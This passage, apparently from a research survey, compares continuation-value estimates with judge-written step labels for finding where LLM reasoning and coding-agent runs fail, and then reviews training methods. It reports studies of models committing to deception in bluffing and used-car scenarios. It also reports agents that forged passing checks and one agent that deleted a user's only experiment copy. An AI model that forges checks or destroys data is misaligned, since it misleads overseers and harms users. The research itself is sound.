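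Measuring the size of a drop can take even more continuations. Near a V of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of √(0.5/K), which is 0.25 with 8 continuations at each prefix and 0.10 with 50. A drop of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero only with 200 continuations at each prefix. If V falls by 0.06 per step, the number rises to more than 500. Continuations are therefore good at finding large, sudden drops, but they mostly give only a rough picture of a gradual decline.

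In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) checked how often a small sample of continuations misses a success. They took 40 failed traces by a 4-billion-parameter model, half in mathematics and half in science, and sampled 64 continuations from each of four prefixes per trace. At 76 of the 160 prefixes, the first 8 continuations all failed, but at 28 of these 76, at least one of the next 56 succeeded.

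So more than a third of the prefixes with no success in 8 continuations still had some chance of success. A 0.1 threshold would not necessarily have misclassified all 28, because one success in 64 is a rate of 1.6%, and a prefix with that rate is still unrecoverable for most practical purposes. The test required 10,240 continuations, each with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, to examine four points in each of 40 traces.

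Subhnil and colleagues saved computation by sampling in two rounds. They first sampled 8 continuations per prefix, then returned to some prefixes, many of them close to the apparent point of no return, and used 16. Fewer than a fifth of the tested prefixes received 16 continuations, but these included more than 70% of the points of no return. They calculate that an estimate near the 0.1 threshold still has a standard deviation of about 0.10 with 8 continuations, which is as large as the threshold, and about 0.07 with 16.

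### Searching a long trace

Testing all 64 prefixes of a 64-step trace with 29 continuations each takes 64 × 29 = 1,856 continuations. If each step has 400 tokens and the continuations are about as long as the text they replace, this comes to roughly 23 million tokens. A GRPO group of eight traces of the same length takes about 205,000 tokens, so a trainer could sample more than a hundred groups with the tokens used to locate one fatal step.

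*Bisection* needs far fewer continuations. The experimenter tests the middle prefix first. If V is still above the threshold there, the fatal step comes later, and if V is below it, the fatal step is at or before the middle. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 64 steps need six tests, or 174 continuations at 29 per test. If the fatal step is step 48, for example, the search tests steps 32, 48, 40, 44, 46 and 47, which takes about 1.5 million tokens, as many as seven GRPO groups.

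A sharp drop in V takes fewer samples to locate. If V is 0.6 before the fatal step and zero after it, 8 continuations from a recoverable prefix will all fail less than once in a thousand times. Six tests with 8 continuations each, or 48 in all, would then almost always find the fatal step.

Bisection also assumes that the trace has a fatal step, but most failed traces don't have one. The search ends at step 1 in a capability gap, where every test falls below the threshold, and at the last step in a near miss, where every test falls above it. Testing the problem alone and the complete trace before the search would catch both cases, but would require 58 more continuations.

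#### When V rises again

A worse problem is that V can fall below the threshold and recover. Suppose the true values in a 64-step trace are as follows:

| After steps | V |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | 0.60 |
| 31–35 | 0.05 |
| 36–50 | 0.40 |
| 51–64 | 0 |

The point of no return is step 51. Bisection starts at step 32, finds a V of 0.05 and discards the second half of the trace. It then finds a V of 0.60 at steps 16, 24, 28 and 30 and a V of 0.05 at step 31, so it reports step 31. More continuations would not help, because bisection would report step 31 even if all six values were exact. The search finds a step where V falls below the threshold, but not the last such step. Here step 31 also has the largest drop in V, so a trainer might accept it, but bisection doesn't guarantee finding the largest drop either.

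A real recovery of this size is uncommon, since V can rise from 0.05 to 0.40 at most one time in eight. Sampling noise can produce the same pattern much more often, because a few unlucky continuations from the middle prefix are enough to send the search into the wrong half.

Measured success rates sometimes rise as more of a failed trace is kept. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts, and one failed trace for each. They cut each trace at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. Success rates tended to fall towards zero as the retained part grew, but not always steadily. Kim and colleagues wanted a prefix with a success rate near 50%, and they tested all nine cuts instead of bisecting. Their observation doesn't show whether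 the rises were real recoveries or noise, but either can mislead a bisection.

#### A search that scored 80%

In 2024, Luo, Liu and colleagues introduced OmegaPRM, an automated search of this kind that also produced step labels without human annotators. Subhnil and colleagues later tested a similar search on 818 failed traces, all from their 4B model and all with a point of no return. The search made a coarse pass over each trace, then bisected the interval where V seemed to fall permanently. It came within two steps of the reference position in 80.4% of the traces, testing an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. That is about 26 continuations per trace at 4 per prefix, or 53 at 8 per prefix.

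The score is inflated because the search sampled no new continuations and reused the stored success rates that had determined the reference positions. If four continuations from a recoverable prefix all failed by chance, both the search and the reference would wrongly treat that prefix as unrecoverable. A search with fresh continuations would make its own errors and agree with the reference less often.

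The reference positions are also uncertain. With 4 or 8 continuations, a rate below the threshold means that none succeeded, which at any one prefix is still consistent with a V of 0.53 for 4 continuations or 0.31 for 8. The 80.4% therefore measures how well a search that skips most prefixes can reproduce a fuller scan of the same data, not how often either one finds the true point of no return. This is why Subhnil and colleagues keep it separate from their probes' scores.

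#### Paying for the continuations once

Another way to save computation is to train a small model on the results of continuations and use it to choose the cut in later traces. Jeon and colleagues did this with a network of about 130,000 parameters that reads the hidden states of a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter language model. For each failed training trace, they tried up to eight cuts at paragraph breaks and sampled eight continuations from each, or up to 64 per trace. They trained the network to favor the cuts with higher success rates.

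Once trained, it selects a cut without sampling. Averaged over four models and six mathematics benchmarks, its cuts led to more corrected answers than random cuts. But it learns where restarting the model with an added instruction works best. This need not be just before the failing step, because a cut well before the mistake may work just as well.

### Curves along failed traces

In the curves that Jeon and colleagues measured on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the sharp drop in V was already visible with 160 continuations per trace, which takes fairly little compute. However, ten equally spaced cuts place the drop only within about a tenth of the trace, or about 800 tokens in an 8,000-token trace. Finding the sentence where V drops would require more cuts inside that interval.

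The April 2026 recoverability study by Zhu and colleagues uses even less compute because it samples continuations from only one prefix per failed trace, ending just before the reasoning became invalid. A little over 20% of the traces had at least one successful continuation.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that in these cases the model failed because of the path it happened to take, not because there was no workable path. The result supports this, but it does not show how much the invalid paragraph lowered V. Measuring that would require a second set of continuations from just after the paragraph. If V was 0.05 before it and 0.04 after it, the paragraph hardly mattered, even though the trace counts as recoverable. The 20% figure also depends on the number of continuations. With a V of 0.02, 10 continuations have an 18% chance of at least one success, and 100 have an 87% chance.

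### What the estimate depends on

#### Right answers by invalid arguments

A continuation counts as a success whenever its final answer is right, even if the argument is wrong. Subhnil and colleagues note this limit of their labels. It matters most when a model can guess. On a question with four options, a model whose reasoning has failed and that picks at random still succeeds 25% of the time, so V never falls to 0.1 and the trace never counts as unrecoverable. In their data, 47% of the 4B model's failed traces came from problems whose answer was yes, no or a letter.

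Many of those traces still had low values, presumably because the model had committed to the wrong option and did not guess. But a value of 0.3 on such a problem may reflect luck more than sound reasoning. An experimenter could count only continuations with valid arguments, but then someone would have to judge the steps, which has all the problems of step labels.

Graders can also reject correct answers. The grader Subhnil and colleagues used sometimes marked "true" as wrong when the answer key had "yes". Correcting such errors in the labels of the original traces changed the shares of the three kinds of failure by at most 0.6 percentage points.

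#### Temperature

V depends on the policy, which includes the rule for picking tokens. At a low *temperature*, the model nearly always picks its most likely next token, and at a higher one its choices vary more. The same prefix can therefore be recoverable at one temperature but not at another. For example, if the most likely continuation repeats a mistake, the model may recover only at a higher temperature.

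In each set of continuations that Subhnil and colleagues ran, one always took the most likely token and the others used a temperature of 0.7. Suppose that, from some prefix, the first kind succeeds and the second kind succeeds 5% of the time. With 8 continuations, the one certain success gives a rate of at least 1/8 = 0.125, so the prefix counts as recoverable. With 16, if the others all fail, the rate is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the same prefix counts as unrecoverable. Adding continuations therefore made the rate more precise, but it also changed what the rate measured, because the continuation that always took the most likely token had less weight.

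#### Token budget

Jeon and colleagues count the retained prefix against the original token limit, so a later cut leaves fewer tokens for the continuation. In one of their examples, the model keeps rechecking its earlier work and never gets out of the loop.

Their results at larger budgets suggest that the token limit mattered a lot. When they doubled it from 8,192 tokens, the average accuracy of fresh attempts rose by more than 20 percentage points. At three times the original limit, fresh attempts by two of three models did as well as traces they had cut and redirected. These results are for whole attempts, not particular prefixes, but some of the steep falls in V at the shorter limit may have come from too few tokens rather than a bad step. An experimenter could check this by repeating the measurement with more tokens after each cut.

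#### Help from outside

Lee and colleagues showed that V from a fixed prefix can change when the model gets new information. They cut incorrect traces at four points and added a short text before letting the model continue. The text was an instruction to double-check its work, a hint about the problem, or a hint for an unrelated problem. A stronger model wrote the hint about the problem, under instructions not to give away the answer.

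At prefixes where no plain continuation had succeeded, the unrelated hint had little effect on V, the request to double-check raised it modestly, and the relevant hint raised it much more. The same pattern held for the 28 prefixes that turned out to have a small chance of success.

Lee and colleagues interpret this as a lack of knowledge that more thinking cannot supply. Some hints, especially in mathematics, may instead have given the model a strategy it could have found but rarely tried. Smaller models gained less from the hints, so the amount of help needed after a given prefix also depends on the model.

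#### Environments that cannot be replayed

To restart an agent partway through a run, the experimenter has to return its files, web pages and accounts to their state at that point. This is feasible in a simulator or with a saved copy of a computer, and Shen and colleagues restarted their software agents this way. It is much harder on a live website, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. If the experimenter can't restore the state, the continuations start from a different situation and no longer estimate V at the original prefix.

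### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

A related method changes one step and keeps what follows. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents in simulated household and shopping tasks. It takes a successful run, deletes one action and any later actions that are impossible without it, and carries out the rest. If the task still succeeds, the deleted action was redundant.

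Deleting an action and replaying the rest takes about one replay per tested action instead of dozens of continuations, because the later actions are already known. But a failed replay does not prove that the deleted action was necessary. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, wanders into the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the task fail, though the agent could have skipped both the detour and the return.

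Replay also can't test whether actions that only gather information were necessary. If an agent reads a label and then picks the right bottle, deleting the reading step doesn't change the outcome, because the replay still picks the same bottle. But the agent might never have chosen that bottle without reading the label. Wen and colleagues therefore treat all such actions as necessary by default.

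For the same reason, the method works poorly for written reasoning. Deleting any of lines 1 to 5 in the algebra attempt and keeping the rest would still leave x = 7 as the last line. Deletion tests which actions a success needed, but finding where a failure became unrecoverable requires letting the model respond to the change.

### Where a model commits to a deceptive answer

Continuations can also locate outcomes other than wrong answers, such as deception. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) placed four models in five situations where deception is advantageous, such as a bluffing card game and the sale of a used car with hidden defects. The prompts did not include instructions to deceive. In the card game, a program can identify deceptive moves by comparing the claimed cards with the real ones.

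They cut each trace after a sentence, sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share that ended in deception. They call a sentence a *commitment juncture* if it raises this share by more than 0.3, which is about three standard errors at that sample size. Despite the paper's title, this definition is closer to the largest value drop than to the point of no return, because it depends on the size of the change, not on whether the change is permanent.

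To save computation, Merrill and Srivastava first used bisection to look for the earliest prefix from which most continuations were deceptive. They then spent eight more rounds dividing whichever interval had the largest rise in the share of deceptive continuations. They tested 14 or 15 prefixes per trace, about a fifth to a third of the sentences. The project still took about six weeks on 24 graphics processors and produced 91.5 billion tokens for 100,000 traces, or over 900,000 tokens per trace. Most traces were no more than about a thousand words long.

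In a separate test, they sampled 100 continuations after every sentence of 100 short traces and checked how well smaller samples would have matched the full set. When the full set contained a jump of at least 0.3, 10 continuations per prefix located it to within one sentence in 74.0% of cases, 25 did so in 88.2%, and 50 in 94.4%. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because the smaller samples were subsets of the same 100 continuations. Still, 10 continuations per prefix appear to be enough to find many large jumps, though showing that V is below 0.1 takes far more.

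Many traces had no such jump. The share of deceptive traces with a juncture ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The others may have become deceptive gradually or been likely from the start to end that way.

People could often recognize a juncture where there was one. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the text stopped just before the sentence, and in 78.7% when the text included it. The labels are less convincing in one of the five situations, in which a guide leads someone through a maze and any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive. A model that is just bad at mazes would then seem to commit to deception.

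## Do step labels and continuation values point to the same step?

Step labels and continuation values usually point to different steps, at least for software agents. Shen and colleagues estimated the continuation value V along the failed runs of a coding agent and had four language models mark the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step where V fell most.

### Measuring V along a coding run

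The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that decide whether the agent's fix works. The agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and had at most 100 steps, each consisting of a thought, a command and the command's output. It attempted each of 150 tasks eight times, solving 77 every time and 28 never. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it solved between two and six times, because V can't fall much on a task the agent almost never solves, and a failed run is a rare accident on one it almost always solves. The results therefore describe failures on 14% of the tasks.

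Shen and colleagues restored the agent's files to their state at a chosen step by *replay*. They started a fresh copy of the original system, repeated the recorded commands in order, and compared the outputs and changed files with the record. They ignored expected differences, such as timestamps, and discarded any run with other differences. This removed about a quarter of the runs, mostly because a command printed something random, and left 47 failed runs. From each restored state, the agent received only its own earlier messages and continued with the steps it had left.

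An average run took 331 continuations, which the researchers concentrated where V seemed to change:

| Stage | Continuations at each point | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Scan every fifth step up to step 50, then every tenth | 8 | 111 |
| Bisect up to three intervals where V seems to fall by at least 0.25 | 8 | 35 |
| Confirm the largest drop, on both sides | 32 | 72 |
| Certify the point of no return | 24 | 58 |
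| Check just before and just after each labelled step | 16 or more | 55 |

A step passes certification only after 24 failures in a row, which put the upper confidence limit on V at 0.10, below the threshold of 0.15. A single success would push the limit above the threshold. The researchers then searched backwards for the earliest step that passed. All 47 runs had one, typically six steps after the largest drop. In four runs it came before the largest drop, and in two of these it was step 0, so there was hardly anything to locate.

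The controls mostly came out well. On five runs, continuations from step 0 succeeded about as often as the original attempts, allowing for chance. Repeating the scan at 30 points gave the same success rate at 21, although at 15 of those 21 every continuation had failed both times. The success rate differed by more than 0.25 at only one point. In simulated runs with a known sudden drop of at least 0.4, the schedule located the drop to within one step 94% of the time.

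### What the judges marked

The four judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, all from OpenAI. They read each run from start to finish and applied the rubric of Rahman and colleagues. A person with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs under the same rubric, without seeing the outcomes or the estimates of V:

| Position of the label | Four judges, 47 runs | Person, 30 runs |
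|---|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 7 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 7 |

The estimate of V did not fall at 107 of the judges' 162 labels (66%). The researchers could check ten of the person's labels, and the estimate did not fall at five of them.

In one run, the agent decided at step 24 that a security fix in Python explained the bug, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test the idea. Six of the 16 continuations started before step 25 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 24 started after it. The two GPT-6 judges marked step 24. The other two judges marked step 35, where the agent applied the fix six steps after the point of no return.

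The 66% figure makes the labels look worse than they are. The typical run had 75 steps, most of which barely changed V, so a step picked at random would usually show no fall either. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, a real fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would go unnoticed about a third of the time. A fairer measure is the share of the run's total loss of V that lies within one step of the label. That share was 16% for the GPT-6 judges, 14% for the person, 9% for GPT-5.5, 5% for o3 and 4% for a random step.

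The position of the largest drop is uncertain. In 13 of the 47 runs, the researchers never narrowed it down to a single step, and only 13 runs had 32 continuations on both sides of the drop. The researchers also simulated repeating the measurement, treating the measured curves as the truth. The simulated repeat found the same step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The GPT-6 judges weren't far behind at coming within three steps, which they did in 32% of runs, but they found the exact step in only 6%.

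Part of the disagreement comes from the rubric, which limits errors to thoughts and actions that the agent commits to. A judge who follows it should not label a step where the agent only reads a file as an error, yet 81% of the largest drops came at such steps. Edits to the code accounted for only 6% of the largest drops, compared with 31% of the judges' labels. Shen and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from what the agent concludes from its reading. A judge may notice the wrong conclusion only when it appears in the code.

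When a label and the largest drop in continuation value fall on different steps, which comes first depends on how the run failed. In the 17 runs with a sudden loss, 29 of 53 labels came after the largest drop. In the 30 runs with gradual erosion, 46 of 109 labels came before the largest drop, at steps that looked like mistakes but barely lowered the continuation value. Gradual failures are also common in Rahman and colleagues' collection, where about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point.

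### Does restarting at the measured step help?

Shen and colleagues then asked what each method would be worth to a program that can abandon a run and start again. A restart here means a fresh attempt at the task with only the remaining steps, not a return to an earlier point in the run. The *restart point* is the first step at which a fresh attempt would be at least 0.10 more likely to succeed than carrying on. They estimated the effect of each rule from the measured curves and the original attempts:

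| When to restart | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs of these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Largest drop | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Certified point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

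The measured values do better in the last column, but on failed runs alone, the GPT-6 labels did slightly better than the restart point. The labels lost this advantage because the GPT-6 judges also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting those runs discards a success. Shen and colleagues measured V only on failed runs and assumed that a rule based on V would never restart a run that was going to succeed. Under the same assumption, the GPT-6 labels would have done about as well as the measured values. The assumption is generous, since V can dip in a run that later succeeds. The person marked a mistake in only one of the ten successful runs, so step labels don't inevitably flag so many of them.

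The researchers also ran eight real restarts for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for carrying on. In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and carrying on are the same thing, so any measured difference must be noise. In the per-run figures, restarts from step 0 succeeded 26% of the time, against an estimated 27% for carrying on. In the other 17 runs, restarts succeeded 49% of the time, against an estimated 25%. Some of that gap probably comes from choosing points where the estimate of V happened to be low, but it is too large for that to explain all of it.

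None of this is a practical way to run an agent, because anyone who could generate hundreds of continuations per run and had the tests to grade them would just keep one that passed. A working system would need to predict V using little compute.

#### A weaker agent

The study's second agent used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and solved 34% of its attempts, while the first solved 68%. Across 60 failed runs, 14 of the judges' 240 answers named the step where V dropped most, and V did not fall at 63% of the labels. Restarting at the measured point raised expected success by 0.05, while restarting at the judges' labels lowered it by 0.03 to 0.13.

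The comparison with labels therefore held up, but the restart result is hard to interpret. This agent ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, well over the researchers' 35% limit for a trustworthy measurement, so a fall in V often meant only that too few steps remained. The first agent ran out in 31% of its continuations, and excluding runs that had themselves hit the step limit raised its gain from 0.13 to 0.17. Both agents used Qwen models with the same surrounding software, so other agents may behave differently.

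### Where an error shows and where it began

In written reasoning, too, a reader may notice an error well after the step that introduced it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang et al.) gives a medical example about a boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 asserts a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 are plausible statements about genes and immune cells. Step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", but beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic. A checker that reads the steps in order rejects step 5, though the labelled error is in step 2.

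When the tests of each step against its neighbours expose an inconsistency, a language model proposes up to five steps where the error may have begun. It rewrites each one and repeats the tests on the new version. If a rewrite removes the inconsistency, this counts as evidence that the error began at that step. The model then makes a final choice.

With Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, the method found the exact first error in 76.8% of flawed grade-school solutions, compared with 71.0% for a method that only checks forwards. On medical reasoning, it found 38.2%, compared with 28.9%. However, the new method accepted fewer correct traces, 90.7% against 97.4% on the grade-school problems and 72.4% against 80.4% on the medical ones. With a 32-billion-parameter checker, the two methods found the same number of errors in the grade-school solutions.

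The method's advantage seems to grow with the number of later steps an error can affect. On arithmetic puzzles of varying length, the forward checker scored slightly higher than the method on the shortest, 99.4% to 98.4%, but lower on the longest, 46.6% to 56.5%. Tracing the problem back was the most important part of the method. With the smaller checker, leaving out the final choice among candidates cut the share of errors found from 68.1% to 44.9%, below the 56.3% found without any of the method's additions. Evidence from later steps was therefore of little use unless the method traced it to a source.

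Finding this origin is still different from finding a drop in V. Wang and colleagues scored their method against human labels for the grade-school problems and against the position of a deliberately inserted error for the medical ones. They rewrote steps and checked how well they fitted, but did not let the original model continue from the corrected version. Their results therefore can't show whether correcting step 2 would have changed the answer.

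*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that to show what caused an agent's behaviour, an experimenter must restore one state and run the same agent from it twice, with histories that differ only in the suspected cause. Even the continuations of Shen and colleagues don't quite do this, because when V falls across a step, the agent has gained a thought, a command and an output at once. If the command only searched the code, the files are unchanged, so an experimenter could delete the thought, keep the search result and see whether V recovers. This would show whether the agent's interpretation lowered V, as Shen and colleagues suspect.

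### Which target suits which purpose?

The case for values is strongest when deciding what the agent should do next. Restarting helps only if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed than the current one, and judging the text can't establish that. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs where they had made a mistake, because failing tests alerted them to it. Restarting at every first mistake would discard many runs that would have succeeded. Computer-use agents, which got less feedback, solved the task in only 19% of such runs, so labels and drops in V may agree more often for them, though nobody has tested this.

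To decide whether to start afresh, the program needs only the current V and the chance that a new attempt would succeed in the remaining steps, so it doesn't have to locate the failing step. The location matters if the program can go back partway, because it then has to choose a point before the loss.

But V depends on how success is scored. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task honestly, and then forges a result that the checker accepts. V rises from 0.2 to 1, so by this measure the forgery is the best step in the run. Rahman and colleagues found agents that faked results or forged a passing check. They also found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run scored as solved, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. V does not reflect that harm unless the tests check for it.

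The same issue arises in mathematical proofs, where no dishonesty is involved. Suppose a proof relies on the false claim that every continuous function is differentiable. Because the model usually notices and repairs this mistake, V hardly falls at that line. But if this proof never repairs it, the proof is invalid, whatever other continuations would have done. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how such repairs cause false steps to be labelled correct when the labels come from continuations.

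The difference shows up in models trained on the two kinds of label. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained step scorers on three sources of labels, then used them to choose among eight solutions and to find first errors on ProcessBench:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Accuracy when choosing | F1 for the first error |
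|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the last two columns. The three differ little in choosing, and taking the most common answer did better than all of them, at 66.2%. They differ much more in finding errors, where the human labels did best with less than a third of the data. The judge and the continuations agreed on the error's location in only about 40% of the solutions.

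Someone who wants to check a proof or mark a student's work should therefore look for the first invalid step. That step remains invalid when the model changes, whereas V has to be measured again. A safety audit also needs step labels, but the auditor has to look beyond the first mistake for every harmful or dishonest step, including those in runs that succeeded.

It makes sense to use both when debugging an agent. A sharp drop in V narrows the search to a few steps. Reading those steps can suggest what the agent misunderstood, and a further experiment can then test that explanation.

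Benchmarks for locating failures have to make the same choice. Shen and colleagues ranked nine ways of choosing a step, including simple rules such as picking the first edit. The small model GPT-6 Luna ranked first for agreement with other judges' labels but fourth for the share of lost V near the step it chose. A developer who picked it for its agreement with labels would have passed over three judges that chose steps closer to where the agent lost its chance of success.

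## Does locating the failing step make training better?

Methods that use the position of an error usually beat plain GRPO, on average by a few points in mathematics and by more on long agent tasks. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the position itself, because these methods often also sample more text, use a stronger model or a reference solution, or provide a training signal when every attempt fails. Any of these could raise accuracy even if the method identified the wrong step.

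### Measuring values during training

The most direct approach is to estimate V after every step. VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2024), a version of PPO without the value network, does this using several continuations from each step, and takes the change in V as the step's advantage. On grade-school and competition mathematics, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and needed fewer updates and less running time.

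Measuring V takes a lot of compute for long traces. Nine continuations after each step of a 64-step trace use about as many tokens as 288 extra attempts. Yang and colleagues call this kind of branching "prohibitively expensive", and many later methods use a language model to locate the error instead of measuring V.

### Restarting at a named step or a random one

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compares two methods that differ only in where they restart a failed attempt. Both sample four fresh attempts at a problem, cut a separate failed attempt just before one of its steps, and sample four continuations from the cut. They calculate GRPO advantages within each set of four. The update from the continuations does not reward or penalize the steps in the shared prefix.

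Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the step to restart from at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) shows the model its own failed trace and prompts it to identify the first wrong step. If the model identifies line 5 of the algebra attempt, all four continuations start after line 4, so any difference in their outcomes comes from line 5 onwards.

GRPO gets eight fresh attempts per problem, which roughly matches the sampling cost of the other two. The gain of RRPO over GRPO therefore estimates the benefit of restarting at all, and the gain of SRPO over RRPO estimates the benefit of choosing the step. Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 Olympiad-level problems, with three runs per method. These are the average accuracies on four of their ten tests:

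| Model and test | GRPO | Random step (RRPO) | Named step (SRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, strategy questions | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, commonsense | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, materials science | 29.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, physics | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, strategy questions | 62.0% | 68.1% | 66.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, commonsense | 72.3% | 56.9% | 74.8% |
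| OLMo-3-7B, materials science | 51.3% | 37.9% | 55.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, physics | 42.3% | 33.9% | 54.5% |

For the Qwen model, random restarts produced about 70–80% of the gain on the commonsense, materials and physics tests. For OLMo, random restarts did worse than GRPO on those three tests, while restarts at the named step did better. But OLMo's random-restart scores have standard deviations of 12 to 26 points across three runs, about what we would see if one run had collapsed. The OLMo results may therefore be better evidence of SRPO's more stable training than of how well it assigns credit.

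The gains also did not extend to Olympiad problems, the kind used for training. The Qwen model scored 26.0% on these before training, 25.0% after GRPO, 25.7% after RRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. Better credit for mathematical steps seems unlikely to explain a 19-point jump in physics when mathematics did not improve.

A coding experiment gives cleaner evidence. Samanta and colleagues trained OLMo on 383 programming problems and tested it on the same problems with different unit tests. RRPO improved at about the same rate as GRPO, while SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster, so the choice of step accounts for essentially the whole gain in this experiment.

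SRPO may benefit from restarting early and gain little from recognizing the error. Its restarts cluster in the early middle of the trace, whereas random ones are spread evenly. About half of the named steps came at or before the step that Claude Opus 4.5 identified as failing. Of the restarts from those steps, 28.7% produced at least one success in four continuations, compared with 16.3% of restarts from later points. But a restart from the first step would also count as before the error. A method that always restarted a third of the way through would be a useful comparison, much like the length rule that the probes for the point of no return failed to beat.

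Samanta and colleagues also prove that good localization can, in principle, help a great deal. Let p be the fraction of visited states in which some action beats the policy's average by a set margin. If an oracle identifies these states, the number of samples needed for the guarantee falls by a factof 1/p², and the guaranteed improvement per update rises by a factor of about 1/p. With p = 0.1, training needs a hundredth of the samples and the guaranteed improvement is roughly ten times as large. The proof assumes that the oracle is always right, and the model's own judgment is far less reliable.

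### Writing a one-step correction

On very hard problems, restarting before the error rarely helps, so Yang and colleagues train the model on a corrected step. In their method, Intervention Training (InT), the model uses a reference solution to write the replacement step described earlier, usually in under 200 tokens. They fine-tune the model on the correct steps before the error and the replacement, then run ordinary GRPO for 400 updates.

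Yang and colleagues end the fine-tuning examples at the replacement because the model did worse when they also included the successful text that followed. With that text, the fine-tuned model solved 111 of 235 problems in repeated attempts, compared with 202 without it. They suspect that copying complete solutions leaves the model less room to explore.

Because most first errors came after step 50, a hint taken from the opening of a reference solution is unlikely to prevent them. Yang and colleagues compared InT with such hints and with other uses of reference solutions. They report an overall average of 33.7 for InT and 28.3 for GRPO alone, but that average includes the score on the training problems. Separating the two gives a smaller gain:

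| Training of the 4B model | Average of four held-out tests | Training problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| GRPO with hints | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then GRPO | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning on fully rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| One-step corrections, then GRPO (InT) | 34.9 | 28.8 |

Every method that used reference solutions beat GRPO on the training problems, but only one-step corrections also beat it on new problems. The full rewrites came from the same model with the same kind of reference, so the six-point difference suggests that correcting one step is better than rewriting the whole solution. One reason may be that most of a corrected trace is the model's own text, which makes fine-tuning less disruptive. A short correction at a badly chosen step might have the same advantage.

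InT also used sampling that plain GRPO did not. Yang and colleagues kept a correction only if at least one of 32 continuations from it succeeded. For 4,048 problems, that is about 130,000 continuations before reinforcement learning began.

### Different credit before and after the error

A trainer can also leave the traces unchanged and give different parts of them different rewards. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this with Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). A 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores each step of a failed trace, and the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. Tokens before it start with a credit of 0.5, later tokens start with 0, and tokens in successful traces start with 1. The trainer then subtracts the group's average from these credits.

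Suppose that two of eight traces succeed and the other six fail like the algebra attempt, two thirds of the way through. The average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 × 2/3)/8 = 0.5. In the failed traces, VPPO therefore gives 0 to lines 1 to 4 and −0.5 to lines 5 and 6. It gives +0.5 to the successful traces. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would give −0.25 to all six lines of each failed trace. If all eight traces failed in this way, GRPO would give every line 0, providing no training signal, while VPPO would give +0.17 to the correct lines and −0.33 to the rest.

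VPPO raised average accuracy on eight mathematics tests by 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO for three Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each update took about 1.1 times as long. Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that reduce the step judgments to a single number and give it to the whole trace:

| Model | GRPO | Average step score added to the reward | Share of correct steps as the reward for failures | VPPO |
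|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

The third method uses the location of the first error but spreads the resulting credit over the whole trace, and it beat GRPO only once, by 0.2 points. This suggests that VPPO gains from giving different credit to different tokens. Liu and colleagues did not include a random boundary in their main comparison, so it doesn't show that the boundary has to be at the error.

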